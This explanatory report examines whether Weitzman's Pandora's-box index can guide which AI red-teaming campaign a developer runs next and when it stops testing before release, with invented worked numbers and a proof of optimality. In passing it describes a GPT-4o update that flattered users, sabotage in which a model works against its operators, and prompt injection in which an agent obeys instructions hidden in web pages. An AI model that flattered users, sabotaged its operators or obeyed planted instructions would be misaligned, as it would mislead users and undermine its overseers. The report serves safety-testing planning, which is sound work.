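# Choosing what to red-team next and when to stop before release: how far Weitzman's Pandora index applies to AI safety testing

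## What does a developer decide when it plans red-teaming before a release?

Red-teaming an AI model means testing it by deliberately trying to make it do harm or reveal a dangerous ability. Companies that build large AI models do this before release, alongside more routine tests. Because their money, staff and time are limited, they cannot probe every danger to the same depth, so they have to choose which danger to look into next and when to stop testing. Economists call a similar problem optimal search, and Martin Weitzman solved an important version of it in 1979. Whether his solution is useful to a red team is an open question.

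Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, trace the term "red-teaming" to the US military of the 1960s, where a "red team" stood for the Soviet Union and a "blue team" for the United States. Computer security borrowed it for exercises in which skilled attackers try to break into a network with the owner's consent. In AI, the term is used more loosely. Participants in a December 2024 workshop on AI testing, held by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, generally agreed that red-teaming involves acting as an adversary and that no best practices for it existed yet. People often also use the term for capability elicitation, which means testing a system to learn what it can do. The definition above covers both uses.

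In a later guide to red-teaming tools, CSET compares the work to testing a bank vault. A bank that fears cat burglars will give its hired intruders lockpicks and rope. If it worries more about someone talking an employee into opening the door, personnel files are more useful, and lockpicks would only arouse suspicion. The bank can test either threat, but it has to choose which one gets the effort, and an AI developer has to make the same choice among a longer list of threats.

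### Capabilities and safeguards

Capability tests measure what a model can do without safeguards, and safeguard tests check whether those safeguards work. A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model's abilities from causing harm, such as training that makes the model refuse certain requests, a classifier (a separate program that screens requests and answers), or a limit on who gets access.

Capability tests nearly always use proxies. In an example from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), testers ask the model questions about synthesising a pathogen, because they can't give the model to an amateur and wait to see whether a bioweapon results. The tests aim to provide strong evidence of whether the model is near a threshold of ability that would enable severe harm. Even a perfect measurement of ability would not establish how much harm would follow. *FUSE* (2026), a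 proposed framework for such tests, treats dangerous capability as only a potential for harm, with the actual harm also depending on where the model runs, what its user intends and what the filters catch.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) describes a small experiment in which two models with similar dangerous knowledge differed widely in how often they complied with dangerous requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both reached 70 to 75% accuracy on open-ended questions about dangerous chemistry, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10 to 15%. Anyone who had tested only knowledge would have rated the two models about equally dangerous.

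Developers test different versions of the same model depending on whether they are measuring its abilities or its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that experts red-teaming for biological and chemical weapons generally used an earlier "helpful-only" version with the harmlessness safeguards removed, because refusals would have made the model look less able than it was. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports results on both abilities and safeguards for one model. Astra built a working attack that escaped a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the machine underneath. It also refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's protections), against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Besides naming a subject such as "cyber", a test plan therefore needs to state which version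 the team will attack and whether the team is looking for an ability or for a hole in the protections.

### Risk categories, campaigns and system cards

A risk category is one kind of danger that a developer tests for. Lists of these categories differ. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reproduces a 2023 list by Toby Shevlane and colleagues that includes cyber-offence, deception, persuasion, weapons acquisition, AI development and self-proliferation, which is a model's ability to spread copies of itself.

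This report refers often to four categories of red-teaming. *Cyber* covers help with breaking into computer systems, and *biology* covers help with biological weapons. In both, the usual worry is a malicious user. In *prompt injection*, a third party hides instructions in a web page or an email in the hope that an AI agent will read and obey them. In *sabotage*, the worry is that the model itself works against the people who run it, even without a malicious person involved.

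A campaign is one round of red-teaming in one risk category. The methods used in a campaign vary a good deal. Inie and colleagues counted 12 strategies and 35 techniques in their interviews with practitioners, which *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) summarises. For planning purposes, though, a campaign is a single purchase that gives the developer a result.

The public sees these results, if at all, in a system card, a document published with a new model that describes its abilities, its safeguards and the reasoning behind the release. Anthropic's September 2026 card has more than 200 pages and groups its tests into seven areas: catastrophic risks, cyber, harmful requests, agent safety, alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developers intend), model welfare, and general capabilities. Not all of these are risk categories in the sense above. General capabilities, for example,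 include office work and mathematics.

### Which campaign next, and when to stop

During testing, the developer repeatedly decides whether to keep testing and, if so, which category to test next. Once it stops, it may release the model, release it in a restricted form, or hold it back. Barlow (2026) reported in *‘Releasing a model this capable comes with risks’* that Anthropic had kept its Mythos model from the public for months before launching a version with extensive safety controls. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and gave a small number of trusted partners the same model without those safeguards.

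Every further campaign uses up scarce expert hours, computing power and calendar time. For one exercise on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic paired five biologists with specialists in language models and gave them 16 hours, and independent experts then had to grade the output. Computing power matters most when language models carry out the attacks. In two of the six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, work went on for six or seven months before release. Until a model is released, it earns nothing and helps nobody, including the security engineers who would use it to find and repair flaws.

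The order of campaigns matters because, in practice, results come in one by one, and an early result can change what is worth doing next. Order would hardly matter if the developer were going to run every campaign regardless and act on the results only at the end.

A developer can decide to end the testing. There is a case for doing so after a blocking finding, which is a test result serious enough on its own to prevent release until the developer fixes the problem. The fix will change the model, so further results on the old version may be out of date. It is unclear how often developers treat a finding as blocking. Testers found problematic behaviour in all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, but the developer did not decide against release in any of them.

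Those exercises are several years old. OpenAI handled Astra differently in 2026, when evidence about one category redirected the work while testing was still going on. An early assessment suggested that the model might reach what the company calls Critical cyber capability, which means finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. After additional evaluations, OpenAI announced on September 1 that it now believed Astra did reach that level. In the several weeks before the announcement, the company had already been delaying parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested the safeguards, and a new wave of red-teaming was under way.

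Evidence can also come too late to affect a release decision. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described Fable 5, which was already on the market, as posing very low alignment risk. By September, Anthropic had raised its assessment of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of incidents involving its models in cybersecurity tests. The change is modest, but the people who decided on the June release did not have that evidence.

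A developer also cannot count on testers to choose a good testing order on their own. Feffer and colleagues describe crowdworkers with little time who kept returning to the same risk area because harmful outputs were easy to produce there. Areas that were harder to attack might go entirely untested.

### Expected value, updating and independence

Any rule for ordering campaigns needs three ideas from probability. The numbers in this part are invented and serve only to show the arithmetic.

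The *expected value* of a gamble is its average result over many repetitions, calculated by multiplying each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose a cyber campaign costs 40 units, has a 0.20 chance of finding a serious flaw, and averts a loss of 1,000 if it finds one. The expected benefit is 0.20 × 1,000 = 200, which leaves 160 after subtracting the cost.

The same arithmetic shows how much the order matters. Suppose a prompt-injection campaign costs 10 and has a 0.50 probability of producing a blocking finding, while a biology campaign costs 100 and has a 0.02 probability. Any blocking finding ends the round. If prompt injection goes first, the developer always pays 10 and pays the other 100 only half the time, so the expected cost is 10 + 0.50 × 100 = 60. If biology goes first, the expected cost is 100 + 0.98 × 10 = 109.8. Running prompt injection first therefore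 saves nearly 50 on average. But expected cost alone doesn't determine the best order, because a biology flaw may be vastly worse than a prompt-injection flaw, and a team that starts with prompt injection and then runs out of time will have tested only for the lesser danger.

*Updating* means revising a probability when evidence arrives. Suppose 20 of 100 models have a serious cyber flaw, and a quick automated scan raises an alarm on 80% of the flawed models and 10% of the sound ones. That makes 16 true alarms and 8 false ones. A developer whose model sets off the alarm should raise its estimate of the chance of a flaw from 20% to 16 in 24, or about 67%. If the scan raises no alarm, the estimate should fall to 4 in 76, or about 5%.

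Two categories are *independent* if learning whether one has a flaw does not change the probability that the other does. Suppose the chance of a cyber flaw is 0.20 and the chance of a prompt-injection flaw is 0.50. If the two are independent, both flaws occur together with probability 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10, and a developer who discovers the cyber flaw should still put the chance of a prompt-injection flaw at 0.50. Now suppose instead that both occur together with probability 0.18, perhaps because the same weak training causes both. Discovering the cyber flaw then raises the chance of a prompt-injection flaw to 0.18 ÷ 0.20 = 0.90, while ruling it out lowers that chance to 0.32 ÷ 0.80 = 0.40. In this second case, a cyber campaign also provides information about prompt injection at no extra cost.

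### A candidate rule

The economist Martin Weitzman published the 1979 solution in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*. In the paper, a searcher, Pandora, faces closed boxes, each with an unknown prize inside and a fee for opening it. Pandora's rule gives each closed box a single number, its index, which determines which box to open next and when to stop. If a risk category is like a box and a red-teaming campaign is like opening it, a developer could use the rule to decide which category to test next and when to stop testing.

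Weitzman's index is a candidate method for planning red-teaming, but no developer is known to use it, and what companies publish suggests that they rely a good deal on judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company policies, credits the chip maker NVIDIA with a clear ranking of hazards by severity, likelihood and controllability, but gives it only half marks on that criterion and recommends publishing the scores behind the ranking. Commenting on Anthropic's latest system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a new risk threshold, though he thinks the decisions are mostly good. In its September card, Anthropic says it may skip laborious studies of models that do not push the frontier, because the results are unlikely to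 change its risk assessment. This is the closest these documents come to search theory. Anthropic is right to consider whether a test could change a decision before running it, but this is still far from using an index.

Weitzman proved his rule optimal for opening boxes, but warned that it "does not readily generalize". He had left out, among other things, correlated prizes, parallel searches, risk aversion, and rewards collected during the search. These omissions raise several questions about applying the rule to red-teaming.

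The most basic difficulty in applying Weitzman's index to red-teaming is deciding what counts as the prize. Pandora may open many boxes but receives only one reward, as *The Gittins Index* (2025) emphasises, whereas a developer that finds one flaw in cyber and another in biology has reason to fix both. The index also requires a cost, a probability and a value for every category, and it is not obvious where a developer would get them. It assumes that the boxes are independent, which is doubtful because all the campaigns attack the same model. It also assumes that opening a box reveals everything inside, which is doubtful because a red-teaming campaign that finds no weakness does not prove that none exists.

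Red teams already have ways to allocate their budgets, and an index would have to improve on them. Pandora stops when the best prize she has found exceeds the index of every closed box, but a developer may have committed to release conditions that it must meet however favourable the average result. Pandora's choice is also final, whereas a developer can release a model to a few users, watch what happens, and withdraw it.

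## What does Pandora's rule say, and why is it optimal?

Pandora faces a fixed set of closed boxes. For each box, she knows the probability distribution of the prize inside, X, and the cost of opening it, c. The prizes are independent. She opens boxes one at a time, in any order, and learns the exact value of each prize. When she stops, she keeps only the best prize she has found, or a fallback value if that is larger. The fallback is available even if she opens no boxes. She pays for every box she opens, and she wants to maximize the expected value of what she keeps minus her expected total cost.

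Weitzman had ordinary economic decisions in mind. A worker looking for a new job spends time and effort finding out what each employer offers, and can keep the current job if nothing better turns up. A company develops rival technologies for making the same product, knowing that it will use only one of them.

In principle, Pandora can find the best plan by working backwards. She works out what to do when one box remains closed, then when two remain, and so on, for every possible set of closed boxes and every possible best prize in hand. But 20 boxes have more than a million subsets. Weitzman showed that she can instead calculate one number for each box.

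### The index and the two rules

Suppose that only one closed box is left and Pandora already holds a sure prize worth z. If she stops, she has z. If she opens the box, she pays c and ends up with whichever is larger, X or z. The index of the box is the value of z at which she is indifferent between the two:

z = E[max(X, z)] − c

Here E[ ] stands for the expected value. Subtracting z from both sides and rearranging gives the more common form:

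c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the prize exceeds z, counted as zero when the prize is below z. This average falls as z rises, so a box with a positive cost has exactly one index. A higher cost lowers the index, and larger prizes raise it.

Pandora's rule has two parts:

- *Selection:* if Pandora opens another box, she should open the closed box with the highest index.
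- *Stopping:* she should stop as soon as the best prize in hand, counting the fallback value, exceeds the index of every closed box.

The index of a box depends only on that box, so adding or removing a box doesn't change the other indices. Pandora can also set the whole order before she opens any box, because what she finds affects only when she stops.

### Two technologies

Weitzman illustrated the rule with a research department considering two technologies, alpha and omega. Both would make the same product, so the company will use at most one. The figures below omit the interest and development times in his version and assume a fallback value of zero.

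| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of development | 15 | 20 |
| Possible savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 |
| Expected saving | 77.5 | 48 |
| Worst case | 55 | 0 |
| Net value if it is the only option | 62.5 | 28 |
| Index | 70 | 140 |

Under Pandora's rule, the department should start with omega because it has the higher index. Omega's index is 140, because 0.2 × (240 − 140) = 20, while alpha's is only 70, because 0.5 × (100 − 70) = 15. Most people would develop alpha first, since it is cheaper, has a higher expected saving and a better worst case, and is less variable.

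If it does, it pays 20. With probability 0.2 it finds the saving of 240 and stops. Otherwise it develops alpha, for an expected 77.5 − 15 = 62.5. The value of this plan is −20 + 0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × 62.5 = 78.

Now suppose the department starts with alpha. As Beyhaghi and Cai (2023) point out in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, it should then develop omega whatever alpha turns out to be worth. If alpha is worth 100, developing omega gives an expected value of −20 + 0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × 100 = 108. If alpha is worth 55, developing omega gives 72. Both are better than stopping. The value of starting with alpha is therefore −15 + 0.5 × 108 + 0.5 × 72 = 75.

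Both plans end with omega if it works and alpha if it doesn't. The only difference is that a department that starts with omega doesn't have to pay 15 for alpha if omega works. That happens with probability 0.2, so the average saving is 3, which is the whole gap between 78 and 75. With interest at 10% per period, and with omega taking two periods to develop and alpha one, the values become 56.3 and 55.9, so starting with omega is still better.

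Alpha is still the more valuable project, because the department would have 62.5 without omega but only 28 without alpha. The more valuable option isn't always the one to investigate first.

A natural alternative to the index is to look one step ahead and open the box with the largest expected gain over the prize already in hand, net of the cost of opening it. *The Gittins Index* gives an example in which this method fails. Pandora holds a prize of 10 and has two closed boxes, each costing 1 to open. One contains 14 with probability 1/2, the other contains 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. The expected gain is 1 for the 14 box and 0.6 for the 18 box, so the one-step method opens the 14 box first. The indices are 12 and 13 respectively, so Pandora's rule opens the 18 box first. Starting with the 14 box has an expected value of 11.3, compared with 11.4 for starting with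 the 18 box. The loss is small here, but in other cases it can be arbitrarily large.

### Why bad outcomes don't affect the order

Alpha's index would still be 70 if its lower saving were 0 or 69 instead of 55, because the formula counts only the amount by which a prize exceeds the index. Shifting probability among prizes below the index therefore doesn't change it.

Lowering a prize that is already below a box's index makes the search as a whole less valuable, but it doesn't change when Pandora should open the box. If alpha's lower saving fell from 55 to 0, the best plan would be worth 56 instead of 78. But she could open alpha at any time, and Weitzman argues that the only reason to open a box *now* is the chance of finding something good enough to end the search. If the prize is below the index, she moves on to the next box however low it is.

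Stretching the upper end of the distribution, by contrast, can raise the index even when the expected saving stays the same. If omega offered 480 with probability 0.1 instead of 240 with probability 0.2, the expected saving would still be 48, but the index would double from 140 to 280. Weitzman considered it a major result that, other things being equal, Pandora should start with long shots that have large payoffs, even though each will probably yield nothing.

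### Boxes with two outcomes

Many boxes either contain a prize of a certain size or contain nothing. Suppose that a box holds R with probability p and is otherwise empty. If the index z is between 0 and R, only the prize R can beat it, so the definition becomes c = p × (R − z), and therefore:

z = R − c/p

For omega, this gives 240 − 20/0.2 = 140, as before. The term c/p is what Pandora would spend on average if she had an endless supply of identical boxes and kept opening them until she found a prize, because she would open 1/p boxes on average at a cost of c each. The index is what she would have left, on average, after subtracting that cost from the prize.

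The formula holds only if the expected prize, pR, is larger than the cost. If it is smaller, the index is negative, and a searcher with a fallback value of zero never opens the box.

For a box with two outcomes, Weitzman also writes the index as (pR − c)/p, the expected net gain divided by the chance of success. When two boxes have the same expected net gain, the one less likely to succeed comes first. If every box has the same prize R, the ranking depends only on c/p, and Pandora should first open the box with the greatest chance of success per unit of cost. This rule was already well known for finding a lost object. With any set of such boxes, she stops at her first success, because its prize R is above the index of the box she has just opened and the remaining indices are lower still.

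### Why no other policy does better

Weitzman proves the rule optimal by induction on the number of boxes. He assumes that it is optimal for some number of boxes, adds one more, and shows that any plan starting with a lower-index box improves if Pandora opens the highest-index box first. The algebra is long, and Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl (2016), in *Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search*, found a much shorter argument while studying auctions in which bidders must pay to learn an item's value to them.

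*Pandora's Box and Index Policies* (Singla, 2022) explains the argument using an investor who pays the cost c of opening a box in return for any part of the prize above a cap. On average, the investor makes money if the cap is low and loses money if it is high. The deal is fair when the expected surplus above the cap equals c, which by definition happens when the cap equals the index.

Each prize X is the sum of two parts. The *capped prize*, K, is the smaller of X and z. The *surplus*, S, is the remainder, max(X − z, 0). The expected surplus, E[S], equals the cost c.

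**No policy can earn more than the expected value of the largest capped prize.** Take any policy at all. For each box, let I be 1 if Pandora opens it and 0 if she doesn't, and let A be 1 if she keeps its prize and 0 if she doesn't. Her expected earnings are the sum over all boxes of

E[A·X − I·c]

Pandora has to decide whether to open a box before she sees what is in it, and the boxes she has already opened tell her nothing about it. Her decision is therefore independent of the surplus, so E[I·c] = E[I] × E[S] = E[I·S]. Replacing the cost in this way, and writing X as K + S, turns her expected earnings into the sum of

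E[A·K − (I − A)·S]

The second term is a penalty that applies when Pandora opens a box, finds a prize above the index, and then keeps something else. Since she can't keep a prize without opening its box, I − A is never negative, and the penalty can only reduce her earnings. Without it, her expected earnings would be the sum of E[A·K] over the boxes. She keeps only one prize, so A is 1 for at most one box, and this sum can't be larger than the expected value of the largest K. A fallback value can be treated as an open box whose capped prize equals the fallback.

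**Pandora's rule earns exactly this amount, for two reasons.** The first is that she never incurs the penalty. Suppose she finds a prize above the index of the box she has just opened. No closed box has a higher index than that box, so she stops. Her earlier prizes were no better than that index, or she would have stopped before opening the box. The new prize is therefore the best she has found, and she keeps it.

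The other is that she always keeps the prize with the largest capped value. If the prize she keeps is no higher than its own index, its capped value is the prize itself. The other open boxes hold nothing better, and the closed ones have indices below it, or she would still be searching. If the prize is above its index, its capped value is the index. It came from the last box she opened, so all earlier prizes were at or below that index, and the closed boxes have indices no higher than it. In both cases no other box has a larger capped value. ∎

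We can check the argument on alpha and omega. Alpha's capped saving is 70 or 55, and omega's is 140 or 0. The expected value of the larger of the two is 0.2 × 140 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 55) = 78, which is what the department earns by starting with omega. The penalty also explains the loss from starting with alpha. When alpha is worth 100, it exceeds its index by 30, and the department gives up that 30 if omega then turns out to be worth 240. This happens with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the average loss is 3.

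The same formula gives the value of a whole search before Pandora opens any box. *Pricing Pandora's Boxes* (2026) uses it for a buyer who has a fallback of zero and takes the inspection prices as given. A seller sets those prices to maximise expected revenue.

Beyhaghi and Cai credit an earlier version of Kleinberg and his co-authors' argument to Armstrong and Vickers and say that two other groups discovered it independently. The argument is now the standard way to teach the result. Chawla (2026), in *Optimization with Costly Information*, presents it as spreading the cost of opening a box over its best prizes. The searcher recovers that cost only by accepting one of those prizes whenever it appears, a condition Chawla calls a "promise of payment".

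### The Gittins index

Weitzman's index is a special case of one that the mathematician John Gittins developed in the 1970s for the *multi-armed bandit* problem. In this problem, a gambler repeatedly chooses which of several slot machines, or arms, to pull. Each pull pays something and may change the state of that machine but not the others, and later rewards count for less. The problem had a reputation for being impossible to solve.

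Gittins solved the bandit problem by comparing each arm with a machine that pays a known, steady amount. *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, by Weber, explains that an arm's index is the steady payment at which the gambler would be indifferent between the arm and the machine. The best policy is to always pull the arm with the highest index. As with omega, that arm can be one that looks worse on average. In one of Weber's examples, a drug with a short and mediocre record has an index of 0.5163, while a drug with a longer and slightly better record has an index of 0.5156. The first drug's index is higher because it has been tested less, which leaves more room for it to turn out well.

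A box is a simple arm. The first pull costs c and reveals the prize, and the second collects it. The box's Gittins index is z while it is closed and X once it is open. The lower of the two is the capped prize from the proof. Weber had already used this idea in his 1992 proof of Gittins's theorem, where he called the lowest index an arm has had so far its *prevailing charge*.

The connection is useful because the general theorem covers options that take several steps to investigate. Weitzman left out research that a company pays for in stages and can abandon halfway, which he thought was very hard to model well. Beyhaghi and Cai report that Kleinberg and his co-authors proved a version of Pandora's rule optimal for boxes with several paid stages of inspection. The searcher recalculates the index after each stage and always continues with the box that has the highest index. The stages must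 come in a fixed order. If Pandora can choose between even two ways of inspecting each box, such as a quick look and a thorough one, the problem becomes NP-hard, according to Chawla, so no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time.

### What the proof assumes

The short proof makes it fairly easy to see where each assumption matters.

| Assumption | Where the proof needs it |
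|---|---|
| Pandora knows every cost and every prize distribution in advance | She can't calculate an index without them |
| Prizes are independent | Otherwise earlier boxes would affect her estimate of the surplus in the next one |
| Opening a box reveals its prize exactly | She has to recognise the best prize and know when it beats the remaining indices |
| She keeps one prize and collects it at the end | Otherwise the largest capped prize would not limit her earnings |
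| She must open a box before taking its prize | This keeps the penalty from turning into a bonus |
| Earlier prizes stay available | She may need to go back to one |
| She can open any box next, and as many as she likes | She has to work down the list until the stopping rule applies |
| She opens one box at a time | She must be able to stop before paying for the next |
| No new boxes appear | A new box could have a higher index than one she has already opened |
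| She cares only about expected value, and costs simply add up | The proof adds and subtracts averages |

Weitzman listed most of these limitations himself, but not the requirement that Pandora open a box before taking it. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, identifies that requirement as a source of the rule's simplicity. Weitzman considered uncertain costs harmless if they are independent of everything else, because Pandora can use their averages. He was more concerned about correlated prizes and about rewards that she collects while still searching, both of which are serious difficulties.

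Opening several boxes at once can be very wasteful. Kleinberg and colleagues consider many identical boxes, each with a small chance of a huge prize. Suppose each box costs 0.9 to open and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing 1,000. A searcher who opens them one by one until a prize appears spends 900 on average and comes out about 100 ahead. A searcher who must choose a batch in advance and open all of it does best with about 105 boxes. That batch costs about 95 and has only a 10% chance of containing a prize, so the expected profit is about 5. Opening boxes in parallel saves time, but under the rule that time has value only if Pandora discounts later rewards.

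Pandora's rule can also fail when the number of boxes she may open is capped. If the research department can develop only one technology, it should choose alpha, with an expected net value of 62.5, over omega, with 28, even though omega has the higher index. The hard part is choosing a shortlist that fits under the cap. Weitzman noted that once Pandora has one, she should follow the rule within it.

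Settling on a shortlist in advance can be a mistake. Suppose there are three boxes that cost 1 each to open, and Pandora may open only two. One holds 20 with probability 0.5, one always holds 10, and one holds 30 with probability 0.2. She should start with the box that may hold 20. If it does, the sure 10 is useless to her and she should try for the 30. If it's empty, she should take the sure 10. This plan is worth 14 on average after costs, while the best plan with a fixed order is worth 13.5. *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loss can be larger. In some cases where all boxes share a single deadline, which works like a cap on the number opened, even the best fixed order achieves only about 78% of what a fully flexible searcher can get.

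The rule can do even worse when boxes have different deadlines. In an example from Qin and colleagues, Pandora has time to open two boxes, but one of them is available only in the first round. Putting simple numbers into their formulas, suppose each box has a 1% chance of holding 100. Otherwise, the expiring box holds 1 and the lasting box holds nothing. The expiring box costs 0.99 to open and has an index of 1, while the lasting box costs 0.9899 and has an index of 1.01. A searcher who follows the rule opens the lasting box first, loses access to the other, and earns about 0.01 on average, compared with at least 1 for opening the expiring box first.

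The index fails here because it ignores the main reason to open the expiring box, its near-certain prize of 1. That prize does not exceed the box's index, so it has no effect on the ranking. Ignoring it does no harm when Pandora can come back to the box later, but lowers her expected payoff when she can't. A red team that has to finish by a fixed launch date, or has money for only two more campaigns, is under the same kind of constraint. For the deadline problem, Qin and colleagues offer a replacement that chooses a feasible list of boxes, fixes their order, and accepts the first prize above a set threshold. It guarantees at least half of the best achievable value.

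## What counts as the prize in red-teaming, and which test comes first?

A developer has to specify what a finding is worth before it can calculate an index for a campaign. When a red team finds several flaws in one model, the second may be worth as much as it would be on its own, or less, or nothing. The best order for the campaigns and the best point to stop testing both depend on which of these is true.

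Invented numbers for four campaigns make the differences easy to see. All amounts are in the same unit.

| Category | Test cost | Chance of a serious flaw | Loss averted by finding it | Expected benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 40 | 0.20 | 1,000 | 200 | 160 |
| Biology | 100 | 0.02 | 20,000 | 400 | 300 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 0.50 | 200 | 100 | 90 |
| Sabotage | 60 | 0.05 | 4,000 | 200 | 140 |

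Suppose for now that the flaws are independent, that a campaign always finds a serious flaw if there is one, and that stopping with nothing found is worth zero.

### Only the worst finding counts

Some safety policies set a level of protection for a whole model. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. (Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026.) If one level applies to the whole model, the most dangerous ability that testers find determines it. If the safeguards for that level also cover the milder dangers, the milder findings don't change the protection required. The prize is then the loss averted by the worst finding, and Pandora's rule applies unchanged.

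Each campaign is a box with two outcomes, so its index is the loss averted minus the cost divided by the probability:

- Biology: 20,000 − 100/0.02 = 15,000
- Sabotage: 4,000 − 60/0.05 = 2,800
- Cyber: 1,000 − 40/0.20 = 800
- Prompt injection: 200 − 10/0.50 = 180

The developer starts with biology, then sabotage, and works down the list, stopping at the first serious flaw. It pays for each later campaign only if all the earlier ones are clean, so the plan is worth 300 + 0.98 × 140 + 0.931 × 160 + 0.745 × 90, or about 653.

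Testing in the wrong order makes little difference here. A developer that works through the list backwards can never stop early, because a flaw in prompt injection, cyber or sabotage is always worth less than biology's index of 15,000. Running all four campaigns and keeping the worst finding is worth about 647, only 1% less than testing in the right order. The gap is small because the biology campaign finds nothing 98 times in 100, so running it first seldom saves the cost of the others.

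A limited budget can change the order of testing. Pandora's rule is no longer guaranteed to be optimal under a strict cap on the number of boxes opened, but Xie, Astudillo and colleagues (2024) prove in *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* that a version of it remains optimal under a cap on *expected* spending. They study automatic search for good settings of a complex system, where each trial costs money. The searcher multiplies every cost by the same factor, λ, before calculating the indices, and uses a larger λ when the budget is tighter.

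In the four-category example, λ = 3.5 gives biology an index of 2,500, cyber 300, prompt injection 130 and sabotage −200. The developer drops sabotage, moves cyber to second place, and spends about 147 on average instead of 203. This is the best plan for an average budget of 147. A company that tests many models a year from one pool of money might treat its budget as an average. For a single release with a fixed allotment, the theorem does not guarantee that the plan is best, and Xie and colleagues rely on experiments for strict caps.

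They also warn against the popular shortcut of choosing whatever offers the largest expected improvement per unit of cost. Earlier work had shown that this rule can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy, because the searcher keeps sampling cheap options of low value. A red team looking for a model's worst flaw could make the same mistake by running one cheap prompt-injection campaign after another.

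OpenAI's response to early signs of Critical cyber capability in Astra comes fairly close to a case where only the worst finding matters. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), those signs, together with a separate security incident and rapid internal progress, added urgency to the company's work on monitoring, alignment and containment across all stages of training. Such broad measures could also reduce the risk of sabotage. But they wouldn't fix an agent that obeys instructions hidden in a web page, so a prompt-injection finding would still have had value of its own.

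### One blocking finding ends the round

Now suppose the model must pass all four campaigns before release, and a serious flaw in any of them, whether prompt injection or biology, blocks the release. The developer wants to reach a pass-or-fail verdict at the lowest expected cost.

Engineers know this problem as the sequential testing of a *series system*, a machine that works only if every component works. The best order follows from comparing two neighbouring tests. Let test *i* cost cᵢ and have probability pᵢ of producing a blocking finding, and likewise for test *j*. Suppose the developer has reached this point in the list with no blocking finding so far. If it runs *i* and then *j*, the two tests cost on average

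cᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)cⱼ

because it pays for *j* only if *i* comes back clean. In the opposite order they cost

cⱼ + (1 − pⱼ)cᵢ

Swapping the two changes nothing else. Earlier tests come before both of them, and later tests take place only if both are clean, whichever went first. Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves pⱼcᵢ − pᵢcⱼ, so running *i* first is cheaper exactly when

cᵢ/pᵢ < cⱼ/pⱼ

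If a list violates this condition, the developer can lower the expected cost by swapping two neighbouring tests. Repeating such swaps sorts the tests by the ratio of their cost to their probability of a blocking finding, from lowest to highest. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025), a review of two decades of work on such problems, credits this result to a 1972 paper by Butterworth.

The ratios are 20 for prompt injection, 200 for cyber, 1,200 for sabotage and 5,000 for biology. This is the exact reverse of the order for finding the worst flaw. The expected cost is

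10 + 0.5 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 + 0.38 × 100 = 92

while a developer that starts with biology and works the other way pays about 203.

The orders are opposite because the size of the averted loss no longer matters. If all four losses were equal, Pandora's index would give the same order. In the example, the worst dangers are also the rarest and the most expensive to test for, so they move from first to last when the size of the loss is ignored. That pattern is plausible for AI risks, but with other numbers the two orders could agree.

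Weitzman was aware of the connection. He shows that his rule also solves a puzzle about a gold-digging machine that may break down in any mine. The best plan is to dig first in the mine with the most gold per chance of a breakdown. In a footnote, he lists the "least cost testing sequence problem" as another name for a puzzle with essentially the same structure. A blocking finding corresponds to the breakdown, and the cost of a test corresponds to a negative amount of gold.

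Unlike Pandora, however, a developer that wants a pass cannot give up whenever it likes. Suppose every blocking finding were worth 3,000. Biology's index would be 3,000 − 5,000 = −2,000, so Pandora would never open that box. Under a policy that requires all four passes, the developer has to run the biology campaign before it can release the model, despite the campaign's negative index.

How much a good order saves also depends on what happens after a failure. If a fix leaves the other results valid, the developer will eventually run all four campaigns, and the order saves little except perhaps time. Suppose instead that each fix amounts to a new model with the same chances of flaws, and that testing restarts. A round passes all four campaigns with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.372, so the developer needs 2.7 rounds on average. The average total cost is then about 247 with the best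 order and 546 with the worst.

Real release policies have some of this structure. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a High capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI calls its pre-launch safety tests "blocking evaluations". At the time, these dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a launch.

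The same document explains why OpenAI decided to widen its criteria for blocking a launch. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. No deployment test covered this behaviour. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the measured results were good and a small group of users seemed to like it, so OpenAI went ahead. It began withdrawing the update within days and later committed to treating problems such as deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch.

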